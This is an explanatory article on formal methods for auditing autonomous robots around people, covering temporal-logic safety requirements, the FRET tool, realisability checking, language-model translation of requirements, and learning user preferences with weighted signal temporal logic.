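# Formal methods for auditing whether autonomous robots are safe around people and act on their preferences

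## What an audit of a robot has to establish

An autonomous robot uses sensor data to work out its movements, without a person steering each one. For decades most factories kept their robots behind fences, but companies now build robots for kitchens, hospital wards and offices, where they move within arm's reach of untrained people. An audit of such a robot is a systematic check against stated requirements, with evidence that other people can inspect. The auditor must determine, before the robot goes into use and again during use, whether it can hurt the people near it and whether it behaves as they want.

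Much of the method comes from software engineering. Engineers of aircraft control systems, for instance, write in a formal language what the system must do, then use a computer to help prove that a model of the system does it. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) argues for applying these techniques to robots that work with people. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) proposes audits for robots that learn their behaviour from data.

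### A cup of tea

Suppose a robot arm in a home carries a cup of hot tea across a table to a seated person. Its gripper must stay at least 0.30 m from the person's face the whole way, and the cup must arrive within 20 seconds. The person would also like the arm to approach slowly.

The distance is a safety requirement, so no preference may override it. The deadline is also binding. It is a liveness requirement, meaning that something good has to happen, here within a set time. Without it, an arm that never moved would pass the audit. The slow approach is a preference, which ranks the behaviours that the requirements permit. There are many of these, because if the cup has 1.2 m to travel, an average speed of 0.06 m/s is enough to meet the deadline.

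Now suppose the arm crosses the table in two seconds and never brings its gripper closer than 0.35 m. It meets both requirements, but the person flinches and pushes the chair back. If the arm instead takes 15 seconds, on a path that passes 0.20 m from the face, the person likes the gentle pace, but the robot fails on safety.

*CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026) measured how much people's comfort limits shift with the position of a robot's arms when its path stays the same. A humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walked straight towards each of 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s, and each person pressed a mouse button when it reached the limit of their comfort. The robot held its arms in one of four positions, from hanging down to reaching 45 cm forward. People stopped it 31 to 36 cm further away with its arms fully forward than with its arms down. From the spread of stopping points, the paper estimated that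 the robot would have to halt between 0.88 m and 1.47 m away, depending on arm position, for 80% of people not to press the button. The distinction between a collision limit and a comfort limit also applies to the tea example, but the distances can't be assumed to hold there, because the participants came from a university community and averaged 25 years of age, and a walking humanoid differs from an arm on a table.

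*Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026) kept a robot arm's safety guarantee fixed and varied how the arm moved. The arm's planner accepts only trajectories that end with every joint at rest, so that the arm should already be still if contact ever happens. The four settings tested each combined a high or low top speed with a short or long clearance from the person, and the setting significantly changed how socially acceptable non-expert users found the robot. *Perceived Safety Assessment of Interactive Motions in Human–Soft Robot Interaction* studied a soft robotic hand that is unlikely to do anyone much harm, and found that the speed of approach and contact still had the biggest influence on how safe people felt.

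An auditor has to ask a robot's user how fast it should move, because not everyone wants a slow robot. One participant in *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), a study of an assistive arm, complained that the arm moved too slowly for everyday use. The review *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* covers one experiment in which people were most comfortable near a mobile robot moving at roughly 0.25 to 0.4 m/s, and another in which people trusted the robot more at 1.0 m/s than at 0.4 m/s.

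An unsafe robot that people like is the more dangerous case, because nobody complains about it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that people grow less cautious with machines as they get used to them, cutting corners and passing closer to obstacles. People's satisfaction with a robot is therefore poor evidence that it is safe.

### Where the robot's behaviour comes from

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. An engineer can write the rule by hand ("if the face is closer than 0.40 m, stop"), or a computer can learn it from data.

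The usual mathematical setting for learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, the probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of reaching state *s′* when the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, and a reward function *R*. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. For the tea arm, a state could include the joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the cup, the position of the face and the seconds elapsed. If the state omits the elapsed time, no reward computed from it can depend on the deadline.

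The reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) assigns a number to each step, which is meant to be high when the robot does what the designer wants. Designers can easily get this function wrong. In Bharadhwaj's example, a robot is rewarded for setting a cup of water down in the right place but not penalized for spilling water over the electronics on the table. A robot meant to hand someone the cup might learn to carry it to them and then drop it.

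In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, often in a simulator first, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Imitation learning instead starts with people demonstrating the task. In the simplest version, an algorithm fits a policy that reproduces their actions. The policy can make mistakes in situations nobody demonstrated.

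A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction ("bring me the tea, slowly") into robot actions. Developers train VLAs largely by imitation, on demonstrations of many different tasks. An auditor who inspects a VLA's contents finds an enormous number of numerical weights and no line of code containing the figure 0.30 m. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists this opacity among the known weaknesses of learned policies, along with poor performance outside the training conditions and vulnerability to inputs altered by an adversary.

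### What a proof covers

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describes formal methods as mathematically defined techniques for specifying how a system should behave and for reasoning about those specifications. The classical model for such reasoning is a transition system. It lists the states, the actions, the possible steps from one state to the next and the starting states, and it labels each state with the basic facts that hold there, such as "gripper within 0.30 m of the face" or "cup delivered". A behaviour is a sequence of states that the model can run through. A specification φ divides behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Formal verification then tries to prove a statement of this form, where ⊨ means "satisfies":

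for every behaviour τ of the model *M*: if τ ⊨ *H*, then τ ⊨ φ

*H* stands for the assumptions, such as those about how the person moves. When the statement is false, a model checker can return a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that ends in a violation.

The people who wrote *M*, *H* and φ may have left something out. In the tea example, φ covers the danger to the face from the gripper but not from the cup, which can scald and may stick out in front of the gripper. In *M*, the arm might brake as sharply with a full cup as with an empty one. *H* might cap the speed at which the person leans forward, but a person who lunges for a dropped spoon could exceed that cap. In each case the proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the real kitchen.

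In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) checked whether a robot called BERT 2 succeeds in at least 95% of its handovers to people. BERT 2 picks up an object and holds it out. It should let go only when its sensors agree that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. The researchers measured the success rate in three ways. A probabilistic model checker, a program that computes how likely a model is to satisfy a specification, gave 99.9995%. In simulation, 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. In tests of the physical robot with ten volunteers, 88 of 100 succeeded.

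The formal model had two faults. It left out the possibility that the robot drops the object. It also let the sensors take fresh readings until all three agreed, so a false reading only delayed the handover, whereas in the experiments it made the handover fail. Once the researchers allowed one reading per handover and entered the failure rates they had observed, the model gave 88.0%, which matched the experiments. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because 88.0% is the product of four rates, 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998, and the first three were measured in those same experiments. The earlier disagreement was more valuable because it led the team to both faults.

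The simulator's automatic checker also changed the requirement "if the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object". It tested what happened when the *sensors* reported that the human was ready. This version passed all 446 times it came up. On the physical robot, where observers judged readiness for themselves, the requirement failed in 10 of 98 tests. All the success rates assume a cooperative person. The researchers set the probability of distraction to zero in the model, and their volunteers, eight of whom came from robotics, practised until they had managed three handovers in a row.

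Software engineers distinguish verification, which means checking that a product meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that it is the right product to build. Proofs are part of verification. They cannot establish whether 0.30 m is the right distance or whether a formula for "slow" captures what the person meant, which are questions for validation.

### Four families of technique

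Kress-Gazit and colleagues sort the available techniques into four families and rank them by exhaustiveness, roughly the share of possible behaviours a technique examines.

Synthesis is the most exhaustive method. A program takes the specification and a model and generates a controller that satisfies the specification by construction. For the tea arm, it would compute a policy that cannot break the distance rule or miss the deadline within the model, or establish that no such policy exists. Synthesis takes so much computation that the model has to be coarse, and might represent the space above the table as a grid of cells.

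Formal verification tries to prove that an existing design meets the specification. Model checking does this by exploring every state, but there can be too many for any computer to search. Theorem proving derives the specified property from axioms. It can handle infinitely many states, but it requires more expertise and its results are harder to explain to outsiders.

A runtime monitor compares the robot's behaviour with the specification while the robot works, and can stop the arm if the gripper has come within 0.32 m of the person. It checks only the behaviour that occurs, but it does so in the real kitchen, where it can detect that the person is leaning in faster than anyone assumed.

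Testing runs the robot through chosen situations, either in simulation or physically. It can be used on even the most complex systems, including VLAs, but it offers no guarantee, because a robot that makes a thousand deliveries without a problem could still fail on the next one.

Methods lower in this ranking are less exhaustive but tend to be more realistic. Two of BERT 2's requirements illustrate this trade-off. One forbids the robot to hand over the object when the person is not ready. The model checker proved it for a model of 15,623 states, the simulations triggered it 53 times without a violation, and the physical tests never triggered it because the volunteers were always ready. The other requirement, which is similar to the tea arm's distance rule, limits the robot's hand to 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person. The model checker could not check it because the formal model contains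 no speeds or distances. In 500 simulations the hand never came that close. Only the physical robot triggered the rule, in 90 tests, and it passed all of them. The simulations also revealed a software crash, once in 500 runs, that the volunteers never saw. Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that no single technique is enough, and this evidence strongly supports that conclusion.

All four families need a specification before they can start. The tea arm's distance and deadline are nearly there already. "Slow" is not, and until someone turns it into something a computer can check, only the person in the chair can judge it. That dependence sets the order of an audit, though a failure at a late step often sends the auditor back to an early one:

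1. Turn the hazards into formal safety requirements.
2. Write down what the people around the robot prefer.
3. Model the person and set the physical limits.
4. Prove properties of the design, and of any learned policy.
5. Enforce the requirements while the robot runs.
6. Test the finished robot and ask people to judge it.
7. Assemble the evidence so that outsiders can inspect it.

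## Turning hazards into formal safety requirements

Turning a hazard into a formal safety requirement takes five steps. Analysts list what could go wrong, then write a requirement in ordinary English for each hazard. An engineer rewrites each requirement in a restricted English whose phrases have fixed meanings. A program translates the result into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Finally, another program checks whether one robot could meet all the requirements at once. In a survey of industrial projects that Luckcuck cites, engineers formalised requirements more often than they used any other formal technique.

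### From a hazard to a structured sentence

In SHARD, a method of hazard analysis, the analyst works through a design with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Suppose the tea arm should stop when the person leans in. Under "omission", the analyst notes that the arm might not stop. Under "commission", it might stop when nobody has moved and spill the tea. It might also stop too early or too late. Under "value", it might stop 0.03 m from the face instead of 0.30 m.

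Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, took their hazards from an analysis of this kind for a robot that helps people get dressed. It covered robot faults and user mistakes, such as moving into the arm's path. Such analyses depend on the situations the analysts imagine. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) notes that its hazard analysis relied on simplified dressing scenarios, so the team ran trials in which people dressed other people, then refined the requirements. One requirement is that the robot safely abandon the task if a snag persists.

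The engineer then has to remove the ambiguity of ordinary English. The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), open-source software from NASA's Ames Research Center, accepts requirements in a restricted English named FRETISH. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe its seven fields: the mode of operation, a triggering condition, the component responsible, the word "shall", a probability, a timing and the response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The tea arm's deadline becomes:

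Upon tea_requested Arm shall within 20 seconds satisfy cup_delivered

FRET offers ten timings, including "immediately", "always", "within" and "before". If the writer leaves the timing out, FRET defaults to "eventually", so an arm that should stop when it loses sight of the face could comply by stopping an hour later.

Mavridou and colleagues could express 334 of 391 requirements, about 85%, in FRETISH. The requirements came from published papers, a benchmark collection and an aviation company. Most of the others needed nested temporal operators or kinds of time bound that FRET lacks, such as a window from 0.5 to 2 time units. FRET also cannot express "for every person in the room". In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) worked around this by using auxiliary variables in 7 of the 28 requirements for an inspection rover.

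### Three temporal logics

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a behaviour as an infinite sequence of steps. Its basic facts, or propositions, are true or false at each step. Formulas combine them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and four temporal operators:

- X *p*: *p* holds at the next step.
- F *p*: *p* holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G *p*: *p* holds now and at every later step ("always").
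- *p* U *q*: *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every step before that ("until").

For the tea arm, G ¬too_close ∧ F cup_delivered expresses the distance rule and the delivery, but allows the tea to arrive next week.

Small differences in wording can change a formula a great deal. Chakraborty and colleagues required the dressing robot to stop when it loses track of the user: "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". With the propositions shortened to *lost* and *stopped*, FRET turns this into:

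G((¬lost ∧ X lost) → X stopped) ∧ (lost → stopped)

The part before the middle ∧ covers a robot that loses track of the user during the task, and the part after it covers one that starts without tracking. The formula requires the robot to be still only at the step where the loss begins, so the arm may move again one step later while the user is still untracked, though other requirements in the set may prevent this. Under FRET's rule, replacing "upon" with "whenever" gives G(lost → stopped), which keeps the arm still for as long as tracking is lost. Most readers would take the two words for synonyms, and an industrial partner of Mavridou and colleagues remarked that FRET's conditions require a deeper understanding of the semantics than a novice would have by intuition.

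Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds an operator for chance. P≥0.9[φ] is true in a state if the future from that state satisfies φ with a probability of at least 0.9. FRET uses an extension, PCTL*, in which φ can be any LTL formula. The dressing robot's requirement to detect potential collisions becomes:

P≥1[G(potential_collision → P≥0.9[collision_detected])]

The position of the 0.9 matters. Suppose potential collisions arise in only 5% of dressing sessions. If the engineer had written P≥0.9[G(potential_collision → collision_detected)] instead, a detector that never works would pass, because the other 95% of sessions contain nothing to detect. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and Mavridou and colleagues placed FRET's probability field after the condition to avoid it. Checking a PCTL formula requires a probabilistic model, such as the Markov chain of the dressing task in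 *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025).

In LTL and PCTL someone still has to decide when "too_close" is true. Signal temporal logic (STL) works on the measurements themselves. In the definition that Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, give, each basic statement is an inequality μ(*s*) ≥ 0 over the measured signals *s*, and each temporal operator carries a time interval. Let *d* be the distance in metres from the gripper to the face, and *c* the distance from the cup to its intended spot, with 0.05 m as close enough. The two binding requirements on the tea arm are then:

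G[0,20](*d* − 0.30 ≥ 0) ∧ F[0,20](0.05 − *c* ≥ 0)

An STL formula also yields a robustness, ρ, which measures by how much a recorded behaviour satisfies or violates it. The standard rules are short:

- ρ(μ ≥ 0) = μ
- ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- ρ(G φ) = the smallest ρ(φ) in the interval
- ρ(F φ) = the largest ρ(φ) in the interval

Suppose the arm's sensors record four distances to the face on the way to the table:

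| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* (m) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| *d* − 0.30 (m) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness of the distance rule is 0.05 m. A fifth reading of 0.28 m would bring it down to −0.02 m, a violation. If the cup ends up 0.02 m from its spot, the delivery has a robustness of 0.03 m, and so does the whole formula. That last step works only because both margins are in metres. An engineer who combines metres with seconds has to scale them first, or the smaller number means nothing. (Some versions of STL also attach weights to parts of a formula, which suits preferences better than safety limits.)

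A robustness of 0.05 m doesn't guarantee that the arm obeyed the rule if the camera can misplace the face by 0.06 m. The arm may also have broken the rule between readings. If the sensors take one reading per second and the distance can change by up to 0.4 m/s, the distance could have shrunk from 0.45 m to 0.20 m and grown back to 0.35 m between the last two readings without changing the recorded robustness.

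### The dressing robot

Chakraborty and colleagues applied the procedure to 146 requirements for the dressing robot. Three of the team had derived these requirements from the robot's hazards in an earlier study with other researchers. An expert on the robot first reviewed all 146. Two researchers then wrote them in FRETISH over ten weeks, and the expert and a FRET specialist checked every result. This produced 117 distinct formal requirements.

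The number of requirements fell from 146 to 117, although some had to be split. To address the hazard of the user obstructing the arm's path, the analysis had recommended tracking the user, giving an alert at a boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop. That wording didn't make clear whether a robot with only an alert would comply, so the researchers split it into three requirements. One of these, to pause and remind the user to keep still, was the same as a requirement from a different stage of dressing. Overlaps like this account for the fall, and the researchers kept the links from each shared formula to all its hazards.

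However, merging requirements can lose meaning. One source requirement is that the robot listens for speech while it gives spoken feedback, and another is that it stops talking when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which requires the robot to stop the feedback once it detects speech. If that were the only requirement, a robot with its microphone switched off would satisfy it.

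The researchers also had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds for corrective action and five ticks (steps of the robot's logical clock) elsewhere. "A high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These figures came from the expert's experience with laboratory dressing experiments, which is a reasonable starting point but weak evidence for a safety limit. Thirty seconds is a long time to leave someone's arm twisted in a sleeve, and a detector that just meets the 0.9 bound misses one potential collision in ten. An auditor should ask what measurements support such a number before accepting it.

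Clarifying unclear requirements took about 10 hours of discussion with the expert, or roughly four minutes per requirement. Nobody recorded how many points needed clarifying. Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours with their aviation partner confirming that the formulas for only 21 requirements matched the intended meaning. The two figures measure slightly different work, but another team would be unwise to plan around the lower one. Formalising can also increase the number of requirements. Farrell and colleagues started with 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller and ended with 42, after talking to domain experts and studying the test cases.

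In the finished set of dressing requirements, 44 use "immediately" and 38 use "before", which together make up 70% of the total. In four earlier projects by Farrell and colleagues, the most common timings were "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint". The difference makes sense because a robot that handles a person's limbs has to react to sudden movements and must not skip a step, but one case study isn't enough to establish a pattern.

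### Requirements that no robot can meet

Each requirement may look sensible while the set as a whole is impossible. A set φ₁, …, φₙ is realisable if:

for some controller *C* and every sequence of inputs *i*: (*i*, *C*(*i*)) ⊨ φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The controller has to choose each output from the inputs it has received so far, and those inputs include whatever the person does. The tea arm's distance rule is unrealisable because a person who may lean in at any speed can close the gap faster than the arm can retreat. The rule becomes realisable only if the engineer assumes a limit on how fast people move.

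FRET splits the requirements into related groups and passes the check to a program called Kind2. Chakraborty and colleagues ran it separately on six categories of requirement. In the safety category, the largest, Kind2 crashed on one group, timed out on two and found four groups that no robot could satisfy. It also timed out several times on the category covering the robot's capabilities and the user's authority. Only two categories, which together contain just ten of the 117 requirements, had no problems. The groups that timed out may still contain conflicts, because Kind2 didn't finish checking them. Because each category was checked separately, the analysis also couldn't reveal conflicts between requirements in different categories, such as a safety rule and a communication rule.

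The four failures in the safety category all arose at the first step, as did failures in three other categories, because the requirements lacked initial conditions. If the requirements allow a tea arm to start 0.20 m from someone's face, no controller can satisfy "always at least 0.30 m", because the arm is already too close. Adding "the arm starts in its parked position" would fix the formula, but someone then has to make sure that the real arm is parked whenever it is switched on. The researchers left the dressing robot's starting conditions for future work.

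Kind2 also found a conflict between requirements about confirming the user's commands. One requires the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Another requires it to use multiple modalities (such as speech and gesture) before confirming when background noise drowns out speech. In FRET, "*q* before *c*" means that *c* stays false up to and including the step at which *q* becomes true. If the room is noisy and the command is ambiguous at the same step, the robot must confirm at that step but also must not confirm yet. A third requirement, for incomplete speech commands, conflicts with immediate confirmation in the same way.

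The researchers proposed a revision that requires the robot to use multiple modalities before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check but do not report the outcome, so the paper does not show whether the revision removed the conflict. The revision also weakens the requirement. The original wording required the robot to confirm every ambiguous command, but FRET's "before" holds even if the confirmation never comes, so a robot that never confirms an ambiguous command now complies.

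### Requirements that hold on paper only

A realisable set of requirements can still fail to protect anyone, and one reason is the word "immediately". In FRET it means at the same logical step as the trigger, which Chakraborty and colleagues point out does not establish zero delay in the physical robot. Suppose the tea arm's gripper moves at 0.25 m/s, its controller takes a reading every 0.1 s, and the brakes need 0.2 s to bring it evenly to rest. The gripper can travel 0.025 m before the controller detects that the face is gone, and another 0.025 m while braking. That total of 0.05 m is the whole margin in the recorded example. An engineer can find the fault by measuring the stopping distance, or by checking a log for steps at which "face_lost" is true and the arm is still moving. A better requirement would have the controller command the stop at the same step as the trigger and bring the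 arm to rest within a stated time.

The propositions can also depend on an unstated assumption that perception works. One of the dressing requirements makes the robot pause whenever it *detects* a potential collision. A robot that detects nothing satisfies this requirement even while pushing into the user. A separate requirement to detect at least 90% of potential collisions reduces the problem, but a robot that meets both may still fail to pause for one potential collision in ten, and the log will contain no violation of the pausing rule. The paper's examples also name the detection differently in the two requirements, "potentialCollisionDetected" in one and "collision_detected" in the other. A checking tool treats these names as unrelated unless an engineer links them.

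Logical analysis cannot reveal that a proposition is false. Someone has to compare the robot's record of events with an independent one, as observers did in the BERT 2 handover tests when they judged for themselves whether the person was ready. Some concerns have no obvious proposition to represent them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a rehabilitation robot that has to keep someone upright without over-assisting, a requirement that the positions and speeds of the robot and the person do not capture.

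### Translation by language models

Few experts can write these formulas, so many researchers now use large language models to write them. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes this as the most common approach and reports that these models outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks.

Language models still make many mistakes when translating requirements into formal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 software requirements to six general-purpose models, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. On average, about a quarter of the formulas were wrong. The most common errors were omitting part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining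 a proposition poorly (29). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement, which is the worst kind of error for an audit.

The models got one short requirement wrong in 83% of attempts. It allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models tended to write the implication in the wrong direction. The tea arm's equivalent would be "the arm may move, except while it cannot see the face". A model making this mistake would write G((tea_requested ∧ face_visible) → X moving), which requires the arm to move when tea is requested and it can see the face, but doesn't restrict the arm when it can't see the face. The correct formula is G(¬face_visible → ¬moving). Newcomb and Ochoa expect their ranking of models to become outdated quickly, and put more weight on error patterns like this one.

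Splitting the translation from English into logic into steps makes it more accurate. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. When asked to translate them directly, GPT-4o got 43.8% right. It picked out 98.5% of the propositions but often combined them wrongly, for example by reading "unless" as a plain "not" when it meant "until". Their method got 88.4% right by having the model only break each requirement down into a tree of conditions, which fixed rules then assemble into a formula. Mavridou and colleagues likewise found, in one of their projects, that translating into FRETISH first gave better results than translating straight into logic.

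That left 13 formulas that were grammatical but wrong. Engineers corrected them within 10 minutes using a diagram of the tree. The speed is encouraging, but they had reference formulas to compare against, and in a real audit nobody knows in advance which 13 of the 112 are wrong. Some errors came from the wording of the requirements. For example, the model translated "as soon as possible" as "eventually", when the engineers had meant the next step. The test set excluded requirements with explicit time limits, which plain LTL cannot express, so the results don't extend to rules like the tea arm's 20-second limit.

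For STL, the model also has to get the arithmetic right. "Within half an hour" must be converted to 1,800 seconds, and "10,000 ft" to 3,048 metres. If the model writes 30 for "30 cm" in a formula that expects metres, it sets the limit at 30 metres, which is impossible to satisfy in a kitchen. Ye and colleagues built a dataset of 28,880 sentence–formula pairs, 73% of which need at least one such calculation. They trained a small model to hand the calculations to ordinary software, and report that it beat previous systems. The model runs locally, so a company doesn't have to send its requirements to an outside provider.

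*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) points out that near-perfect scores on older tests show only that a system gets the logic right, because the tests do not check whether each proposition refers to the right thing in a new environment. For example, a correctly structured G ¬too_close will not keep a robot away from people if "too_close" refers to the robot's elbow instead of its distance from a person.

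Specialists make subtle errors too. An early version of the FRET extension by Mavridou and colleagues used the operator "optional" where it needed "weak". Both operators allow for a mode that never ends, but in that case "optional" imposes no constraint. The team found the mistake by generating thousands of small random models and checking whether each formula gave the same result as a separate program. An auditor can do something similar by hand, by writing down a few behaviours that everyone agrees should pass or fail and evaluating the formula on each. For the tea arm, a 15-second delivery that never comes closer than 0.35 m should pass. A path that comes within 0.20 m of the face should fail, and so should an arm that never moves.

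## Writing down what people prefer

The safety requirements determine which paths the tea arm may take. The person at the table prefers some permitted paths to others, and an auditor needs that ranking in writing to check the robot against it. People find such rankings hard to state. Most can tell which of two deliveries felt better, but few could say how many extra centimetres of clearance would make up for an extra 0.05 m/s of speed.

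An engineer can write people's preferences as a numerical reward, weights on a temporal-logic formula, rules in order of priority, or an automaton that ranks sequences of events. These encodings differ in what they can express and in whether a strong preference can outweigh a safety requirement.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

A robot can learn a reward by showing someone two paths at a time and asking which is better. The engineer first describes each path ξ by a list of measured features, ψ(ξ). The reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·ψ(ξ), and the robot has to work out the weights *w* from the answers. People don't always answer consistently, so many researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each answer as a matter of probability:

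P(A preferred to B) = exp(w·ψ(A)) / [exp(w·ψ(A)) + exp(w·ψ(B))]

Suppose the tea arm has a speed limit as well as a distance rule. The engineer describes each path by its margins on clearance and speed, scaled so that 0 is at the limit. Path A has margins (0.4, 0.1), so it stays well away from the face but moves fast. Path B, with (0.2, 0.2), comes closer but moves more slowly. If the weights are 1 for clearance and 5 for speed, A scores 0.9 and B scores 1.2, and the model predicts that the person will choose B 57% of the time. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the prediction to 95%, so larger weights represent a person who answers more consistently.

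One comparison provides at most one bit of information, so the robot has to choose its questions well. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) start with a large space of possible weights. If someone prefers A to B, the weighted sum implies that the speed weight is probably less than twice the clearance weight, so the algorithm lowers the probability of weights that don't fit this. For each question, it generates two paths that the system can physically follow, looking for the pair whose comparison will remove the largest volume of possible weights. The paper gives a bound on the number of rounds needed. In a driving simulation, the method found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't actively choose or generate their questions.

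*APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, notes that later researchers found the volume-removal criterion ill-posed. For example, if the two paths are identical, the Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a probability of ½ whatever the weights are. Either answer then halves the probability of every possible weight, which counts as removing half the volume even though the robot has learned nothing.

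A newer criterion, information gain, avoids this by choosing questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method, and volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports that users found the information-gain questions significantly easier and preferred the resulting behaviour in both environments where they compared it.

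Comparisons suit preferences that people can recognise but can't put into words. Their weakness for an audit is that a weighted sum lets a good margin on one feature make up for a bad margin on another. Suppose that on path C the robot breaks the distance rule, with a clearance margin of −0.05, but moves very slowly, with a speed margin of 0.5. Under the same weights, path C scores 2.45, well above both safe paths.

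### Weighted signal temporal logic

Weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL) prevents that kind of trade. It starts from an STL formula and attaches a positive weight to each part of an "and" or "or", and to each time step of a temporal operator. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, keep the rules of plain robustness for basic inequalities and for "not". For the other operators, they define the weighted robustness *r* as follows:

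- r(φ ∧ ψ) = the smaller of w₁ r(φ) and w₂ r(ψ)
- r(φ ∨ ψ) = the larger of w₁ r(φ) and w₂ r(ψ)
- r(G φ) = the smallest value of wₜ r(φ, t) in the interval
- r(F φ) = the largest value of wₜ r(φ, t) in the interval

The weighted robustness of φ U ψ is the largest of the values computed at each time *t* at which ψ might hold. The value at *t* is the smaller of two products: the robustness of ψ at *t* multiplied by one weight, and the smallest robustness of φ up to *t* multiplied by another.

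Without weights, path A has a robustness of 0.1 and path B has 0.2, so B ranks higher. With weights of 1 for clearance and 5 for speed, A scores 0.4, the smaller of 0.4 and 0.5, and B scores 0.2, the smaller of 0.2 and 1.0, so A ranks higher. Path C scores the smaller of −0.05 and 2.5, so its score stays negative. Raising the clearance weight makes that score worse, and lowering it only brings the score closer to zero.

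Weighted and unweighted robustness have the same sign for every formula. Multiplying a number by a positive weight doesn't change its sign. With or without weights, the smaller of two numbers is positive only if both are, the larger is positive if either is, and negation reverses the sign. The signs therefore agree at every step from the basic inequalities up to the whole formula. A behaviour that violates the formula can never score higher than one that satisfies it by some margin, whatever the person prefers.

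Someone who inspects the weights can easily misread them. With the weights of 1 and 5, the weighted sum ranked B, the slower path, above A, but WSTL ranked A, the path with more clearance, above B. WSTL ranks A above B exactly when the speed weight is more than twice the clearance weight, which is the reverse of the condition for the weighted sum. A large speed weight increases the speed margin, so speed is less likely to be the smallest term, and clearance sets the score instead. For requirements joined by "and", among safe paths, a large weight therefore means that the person cares less about that requirement.

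WSTL also can't represent every safe preference. If one path has margins at least as large as another's on every part of the formula, no positive weights can rank the first path lower. For example, some people prefer the faster of two deliveries with the same clearance. The faster path has the smaller speed margin, so WSTL can't rank it higher unless the formula also rewards early arrival. WSTL suits preferences about how much room to leave on each requirement, if someone has already written a good formula.

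Karagulle and colleagues tested the method on eight people, who each compared 50 pairs of legal simulated drives in each of two scenarios. The learned weights correctly predicted 77.0% of held-out choices at a stop sign and 91.4% at a pedestrian crossing, compared with 75.7% and 88.4% for the Bradley–Terry model. The safety guarantee therefore did not reduce accuracy in this test.

The researchers then used one participant's data to test pairs in which one drive broke the stop-sign rule. After training on legal drives only, the Bradley–Terry model ranked the legal drive higher in 40% of pairs, and another standard method, a support vector machine, did so in 31%. WSTL ranked it higher every time, as its mathematics guarantees. Adding 50 pairs with an illegal drive to the training data raised the other two methods to 87% and 100%, but this approach requires someone to produce realistic examples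 of unsafe behaviour.

The stop-sign rule requires a speed of exactly zero, a condition that can never have a positive margin. Every legal stop therefore scored 0, and no weights could rank one above another. The researchers replaced the speed condition with a signal worth +∞ when the car is stationary and −∞ otherwise, so the other margins determine the score of a legal stop. A tea arm that must be completely still before it releases the cup would need the same fix.

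### Finding the best weights

The driving study found its weights mainly by trying 1,000 random combinations, with no guarantee that any of them was the best. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program chooses the weights that put as many pairs as possible in the order the person gave, and standard software can solve it to a proven optimum given enough time.

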